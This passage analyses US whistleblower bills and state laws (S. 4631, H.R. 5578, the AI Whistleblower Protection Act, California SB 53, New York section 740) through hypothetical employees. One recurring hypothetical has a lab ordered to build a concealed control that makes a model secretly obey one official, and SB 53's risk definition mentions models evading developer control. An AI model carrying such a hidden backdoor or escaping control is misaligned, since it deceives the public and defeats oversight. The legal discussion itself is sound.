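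The content of the House amendment matters more than the delay. Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026) lists S. 4631 "as amended" but does not describe the change. The House may have replaced the Senate's text with the text it passed in July, which would keep the intelligence exclusion. If the House passes an amended bill, the Senate has to agree to the changes before the President can sign it. Both chambers have little time, because the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 and any bill pending then has to start again.

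Unlike the 2013 amendments, neither version sets an effective date or limits its changes to new contracts, so the changes would probably apply to existing contracts as soon as the President signed the bill. An employee fired before then would probably have to rely on the old law, since courts seldom apply new liabilities to past conduct.

### A right to refuse illegal orders

Both versions would bar a company from punishing someone for refusing an order that would require breaking a law, rule or regulation connected with a contract or grant. This would change the outcome for Ruiz, the engineer who refused to change a failed test to a pass and told nobody why. She would no longer need to have reported anything to be protected. Her company would struggle to deny that it fired her for refusing, since it cited insubordination, so the main question would be whether the order was illegal.

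Either bill would also help Cole, who reported the same order before refusing it. Under current law, the company can try to prove that it would have fired him for the refusal alone. Both bills would protect the refusal too, so the company would be admitting a second reprisal if it used that defense.

The companies' lawyers would use two limits on this right. It covers only refusing an "order", so it may not protect an employee who ignores a supervisor's hint. The order must also conflict with a law, rule or regulation, and a contract term is none of these. If the Air Force's contract requires three tests and a manager orders only two, Ruiz would have to connect the missing test to a legal violation, such as a false statement in the report or the invoice.

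The more serious limit is that the bills may not protect employees who refuse an order they honestly but mistakenly believe is unlawful. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026), like the Senate's text, protects disclosures of information that a person "reasonably believes" is evidence of wrongdoing. The clause on refusals does not mention belief, and a judge would probably conclude that Congress left the words out on purpose. Ruiz would then lose if her employer had changed the contract without telling her and the order turned out to be lawful.

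Shah's right to refuse depends on which part of the order she refuses. Leaving the hidden control out of the documentation may mean concealing a material fact from the government, which is a crime, but building the control may not break any law. If she refuses both, the lab could claim that it fired her for refusing the lawful part, though it would have to prove that by clear and convincing evidence. She would be in a better position if she first put her objection to the false documentation in writing.

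### Intelligence contractors

The Senate's S. 4631 would delete the intelligence exclusion from both statutes, while the House's H.R. 5578 would keep it. Nobody mentioned the exclusion in the short House debate in July. Representative Eric Burlison, who managed the bill, cited a finding by the housing department's inspector general that weak protection had discouraged contractors from coming forward. That finding supports strengthening the law, but it has no bearing on whether intelligence staff should have the same rights.

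The Senate's change would help several of the employees in earlier examples:

- The bookkeeper who found that her company had billed the NSA twice for office chairs could take her dismissal to a jury.
- Section 4701 would cover an analyst at a company that works only for Army intelligence, who may have no federal employment claim today.
- Scientists at a nuclear-weapons laboratory would keep section 4712's protection when they worked for the Energy Department's intelligence element.

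It would also stop a president from weakening these two statutes by designating the office that oversees an AI project as an intelligence element. The designation would still affect other laws, but if Shah's colleague reported the hidden control after the designation, he or she would have the same claim as Shah. For a lab under government direction, this may be the bill's most valuable clause, because a president can make such a designation without Congress.

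The programmer who discovered illegal interception at the NSA would gain less than the bookkeeper. Section 4701 would still require the violation to relate to a contract. If her company's software carries out the interception, the violation relates to the contract's purpose. If she only overheard NSA staff discussing another program, her company could cite Sana Kappouta's case and argue that the violation is unrelated to a contract. She would then need section 3234, which covers any violation of federal law but gives her no clear right to sue.

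S. 4631 has a drafting flaw in its definition of the people it protects. The definition covers a contractor of the Defense Department, "including" an intelligence element within that department, and the employees of both. But these elements, such as the NSA, are government agencies that hire contractors. The drafters probably meant companies that work for such elements, but a literal reader might conclude that NSA civil servants can sue under a contractor statute. The flaw should not hurt contractor staff, because an NSA contractor is also a Defense Department contractor, and the exclusion that the bill deletes would no longer apply.

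Deleting the exclusion would not let employees disclose classified information to more people. The Senate's text keeps the clause that prevents section 4712 from creating any new right to disclose it, and the bill doesn't change the separate provision that contains the equivalent rule for section 4701. But deleting the exclusion would lead to more lawsuits involving secret programs, and the government would presumably claim the state secrets privilege more often. Some intelligence staff would therefore gain the right to sue but have their cases end before trial. They would still get an inspector general's investigation under the statute's deadlines, and an agency head could order the company to rehire them.

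### Reprisals that officials request

Both bills replace the exception for non-discretionary directives with a provision that "it shall not be within the authority of an executive branch official" to request a reprisal. Suppose an Air Force contracting officer orders a company to remove the missile engineer because she reported the altered test. Today the company can argue that it is excused because the order was mandatory and came from an official with power over the contract. Under either bill, the officer would have no authority to order her removal for that reason.

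The new wording would also weaken the defense from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), in which the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for carrying out the government's instructions if Congress validly authorized the work. A company could not easily use that defense for a reprisal that Congress had placed outside every official's authority.

The present statute expressly prohibits a reprisal "even if it is undertaken at the request of" an official, and the bills would delete those words along with the exception. A company might argue that Congress had abandoned the rule. The argument is weak, because the basic ban on reprisals would then have no exceptions, but keeping the sentence and deleting only the part beginning with "unless" would have been safer.

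Companies can more fairly complain that the bills have no defense for a company that removes a worker in good faith on a contracting officer's orders. The officer may lawfully have a worker removed for sleeping on duty, and the company usually can't tell whether that is his real reason. It may be liable to the worker if it obeys and may breach its contract if it refuses. The company might still win if nobody there knew about her report, since a judge could doubt that it acted "as a reprisal". She would then have no remedy, even if the officer wanted her removed because of the report. A sensible company would ask the officer for written reasons and look for other work for her in the meantime.

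An official who requested a reprisal would face little more than he does now. The bills would let an agency head propose discipline for any executive branch official who did so, while the present clause in section 4701 covers only Defense Department staff. If Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, asked a lab to fire Shah, the Secretary of Defense could recommend discipline, but the President would decide whether to discipline his own Director. The bills also make this recommendation one of several actions an agency head can choose from, so the secretary could make it without ordering Shah's reinstatement.

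### Arbitration, former staff and companies

Both versions bar any waiver of the "rights, forum, and remedies" in the statutes, "including by any predispute arbitration agreement". The word "forum" and the mention of arbitration address the Fifth Circuit's reasoning in James Robertson's case. An employee in Texas could then take her claim to court even if she had signed an arbitration agreement when she was hired.

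Both bills would also protect former employees, but only if they made the disclosure or refused the order before they left. Suppose an engineer reports fraud in March, resigns in April, and learns in June that her old manager has told other contractors not to hire her. Either bill would cover her, but not a colleague who resigned before writing to the inspector general. This limit is hard to justify, because people often wait until they have left to report their employer. The urgent-concern procedure has no such limit.

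A less obvious change is that the definition of "protected individual" includes contractors and subcontractors themselves as well as their employees. A small subcontractor that told the Air Force about a larger company's fraud could claim protection if the larger company stopped doing business with it. The ban on reprisals would also cover an AI lab that refused an illegal order from the Pentagon. But section 4701 provides remedies against contractors, not agencies, so the lab probably could not use the statute against the Pentagon.

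The definition also names state governments among the contractors and grantees. This makes it clearer that Congress meant to protect state employees, but the Supreme Court requires very explicit language before a state loses its immunity from suit. Neither bill mentions immunity, so a Texas agency could probably still raise the defense that succeeded in the Fifth Circuit.

Neither bill changes the amount of back pay, the time limits or the burden of proof, and neither defines "contract" to include other transaction agreements. So even if Shah gained every new right in the bill, the statute might not cover her lab's agreement with the Pentagon.

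### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who work on AI for private employers. The bill would apply even if the employer has no government business, so it would avoid the dispute over other transaction agreements and cover staff whose lab helps the government voluntarily, without an agreement.

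The bill as introduced protects reports about two subjects. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. An engineer who found a model's weights on a poorly protected server could report it without showing that anyone had broken a law.

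The clause on danger suits Shah well because it covers national security, while sections 4701 and 4712 mention only health and safety. A model that secretly obeys one official is more naturally a danger to national security than to public health. Shah would have to identify a specific danger and explain how the lab had failed to respond to it. The lab could say that she reported the order before anyone had time to consider it. She would answer that her manager had already passed the order on to her to carry out.

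She could make the report to a federal regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency, Congress, or a person at the lab with authority over her or the problem, but not to a journalist. An inspector general's office would probably count as a law enforcement agency because it investigates crimes.

Under this bill, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could sue if it issued no final decision within 180 days. She could win reinstatement, double back pay, other damages and legal costs. If Shah earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for a year, her back pay would be $600,000 under this bill and $300,000 under section 4701. Like the contractor bill, this bill would bar employers from using arbitration agreements to keep employees out of court.

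The bill as introduced does not exclude intelligence work, so its wording would cover a lab that served the NSA. But it protects only lawful acts and does not permit anyone to reveal classified information. Labor Department investigators, who normally deal with trucking companies and airlines, would therefore need clearances and secure rooms to examine a secret AI project. An employee would have to write an unclassified complaint and hope the department could find cleared staff to investigate it.

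The bill also doesn't separately protect refusing an order. Shah's letter to the inspector general on Monday would be protected, but her refusal on Tuesday would give the lab a separate reason to fire her. The contractor bill would protect the refusal if the order was illegal, so the two bills would work better together.

Supporters reportedly tried to pass the AI bill through the Senate by unanimous consent in September 2026. It had not become law by early December, and it faces the same 3 January deadline.

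### California and New York

California enacted the first US rules written for whistleblowers at frontier AI companies as part of SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company may not punish a covered employee for reporting that it has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. The protection applies to reports made to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company.

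A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or an act such as murder without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

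The law defines "covered employee" narrowly, as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a safety team would qualify, but Shah trains models, so she would have to show that handling these risks was part of her job. The definition fits her case poorly because an order to build something dangerous is likely to go to someone who builds models.

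Shah's disclosure would also be hard to fit within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. A model with a hidden control has not evaded its developer's control, because the developer installed the hidden control deliberately. If the model killed people on the official's private instruction, the lab could argue that the instruction counted as human oversight. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so the lab would cite the official's authority. Shah's best argument might be that omitting the hidden control made a public statement about catastrophic risk materially false, which SB 53 forbids.

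SB 53's procedure favors employees who qualify. An employee must show that her report contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. A court can issue an injunction and award lawyers' fees. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report. SB 53 doesn't give employees a right to refuse orders, so staff who refuse would rely on the older California law that covers orders to break an actual statute or regulation.

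New York's RAISE Act regulates the same kind of developer but, unlike an early draft, contains no whistleblower protection. New York employees instead have section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which applies to private employers in general and covers more of Shah's case than SB 53 does. It protects employees who report, or refuse to take part in, activity they reasonably believe breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and many independent contractors.

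Section 740 therefore protects two kinds of refusal that neither federal bill does. If Ruiz worked in New York and refused a lawful order because she honestly and reasonably believed it was illegal, she could still win. If Shah reasonably believed that the hidden control would endanger the public, she could refuse to build it even if no law prohibited it. She could ask for a jury trial, her old job back, lost pay and, if the lab acted maliciously, punitive damages. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as an imminent and serious danger to the public.

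An engineer may therefore be able to refuse a dangerous order in Manhattan but not in San Francisco, even if the work and the company are the same.

### Can a state protect staff of a federal lab?

If the lab remained a private company with a government contract, state employment law would usually apply. The Supreme Court set a helpful precedent in *English v. General Electric* (1990), when it allowed Vera English, a technician at a nuclear fuel plant, to bring a state claim for emotional distress even though a federal statute already protected nuclear whistleblowers. English said the company had retaliated after she reported contamination. Sections 4701 and 4712 also preserve employees' other rights.

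A state can't regulate the federal government directly, and it can't single out the government's contractors for worse treatment. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it easier for workers at the Hanford nuclear site to claim compensation for illness, because the law applied only to people doing federal work there. A state that passed a whistleblower law only for nationalized AI labs would face the same objection. SB 53 and section 740 are safer because they apply to private companies whether or not they work for the government.

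A general state law may still be unenforceable if it conflicts with federal requirements. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not require a contractor to get a state license before building on an Air Force base, because federal officials had already judged the company fit for the job. Similarly, if the Pentagon lawfully required a lab to remove anyone who had lost a clearance, a New York jury could not make the lab put Shah back on the classified project. It might still award her money if the lab had used the lost clearance as an excuse to retaliate.

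Government ownership of an AI lab would affect whether state law protects its staff more than government contracts would. A government stake like the one in Intel would leave the company private and subject to state law. If the government owned the whole lab and ran it as part of the government, courts would probably treat it as a federal body, and the state could regulate it only with Congress's consent. Staff who became civil servants would have to use federal procedures. If the government moved the researchers to an old military base, the enclave doctrine could also block claims under state laws passed after the base became a federal enclave.

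The Defense Production Act could also hinder a state claim, because it shields companies from damages for acts that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act. If an order told a lab to reassign staff who would not work on a project, the lab would cite that clause in its defense. Its defense would be weaker if the order covered only access to the model and the lab decided on its own to fire Shah.

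### The five gaps compared

The table applies the measures to a lab that is still a private employer. For the contractor bill, it also assumes the lab has an ordinary federal contract.

| Gap | S. 4631 (Senate) | H.R. 5578 (House) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | California SB 53 | New York section 740 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence work | Closes it for sections 4701 and 4712 | Leaves it open | No exclusion in the text as introduced | No exclusion, but federal law may override it | No exclusion, but federal law may override it |
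| Refusal of an order | Protected if the order would break a law related to a contract | Same as the Senate | Not separately protected | Not protected | Protected on a reasonable belief |
| Reprisal ordered by an official | Removes the excuse | Removes the excuse | Contains no such excuse | A valid federal order may prevail | A valid federal order may prevail |
| Loss of clearance | No change | No change | No change | No power over clearances | No power over clearances |
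| Harm that is not illegal | No new category | No new category | Danger to health, safety or national security, and security lapses | Catastrophic risk | Danger to public health or safety |

The contractor statutes already cover some lawful harm, since four of their five categories don't require a violation of law. The AI bill would add the most protection where a project threatened national security without an identifiable danger to health or safety, or where a lab guarded a model so poorly that a foreign government could steal it.

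No measure in the table covers security clearances, and the contractor bill could make that gap more important. If the bill stops an official from asking a lab to fire Shah, the official can still ask a colleague to suspend her clearance. She can't appeal a suspension of a year or less, and *Egan* would make it hard to challenge the suspension in her lawsuit against the lab.

Congress could reduce this problem without asking judges to decide who deserves a clearance. A law could bar a contractor from using a clearance suspension or revocation as a defense if the government's own appeal process finds the decision retaliatory, and could pause the time limit for suing while the appeal is open. The judge would then rely on a finding by the executive branch instead of reviewing the agency's judgment, which was the Supreme Court's concern in *Egan*. This would help only employees who win the appeal,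 and the appeal rules favor the agency. To cover Shah, Congress would also have to let her appeal a short suspension, since a lab can replace her well within a year.
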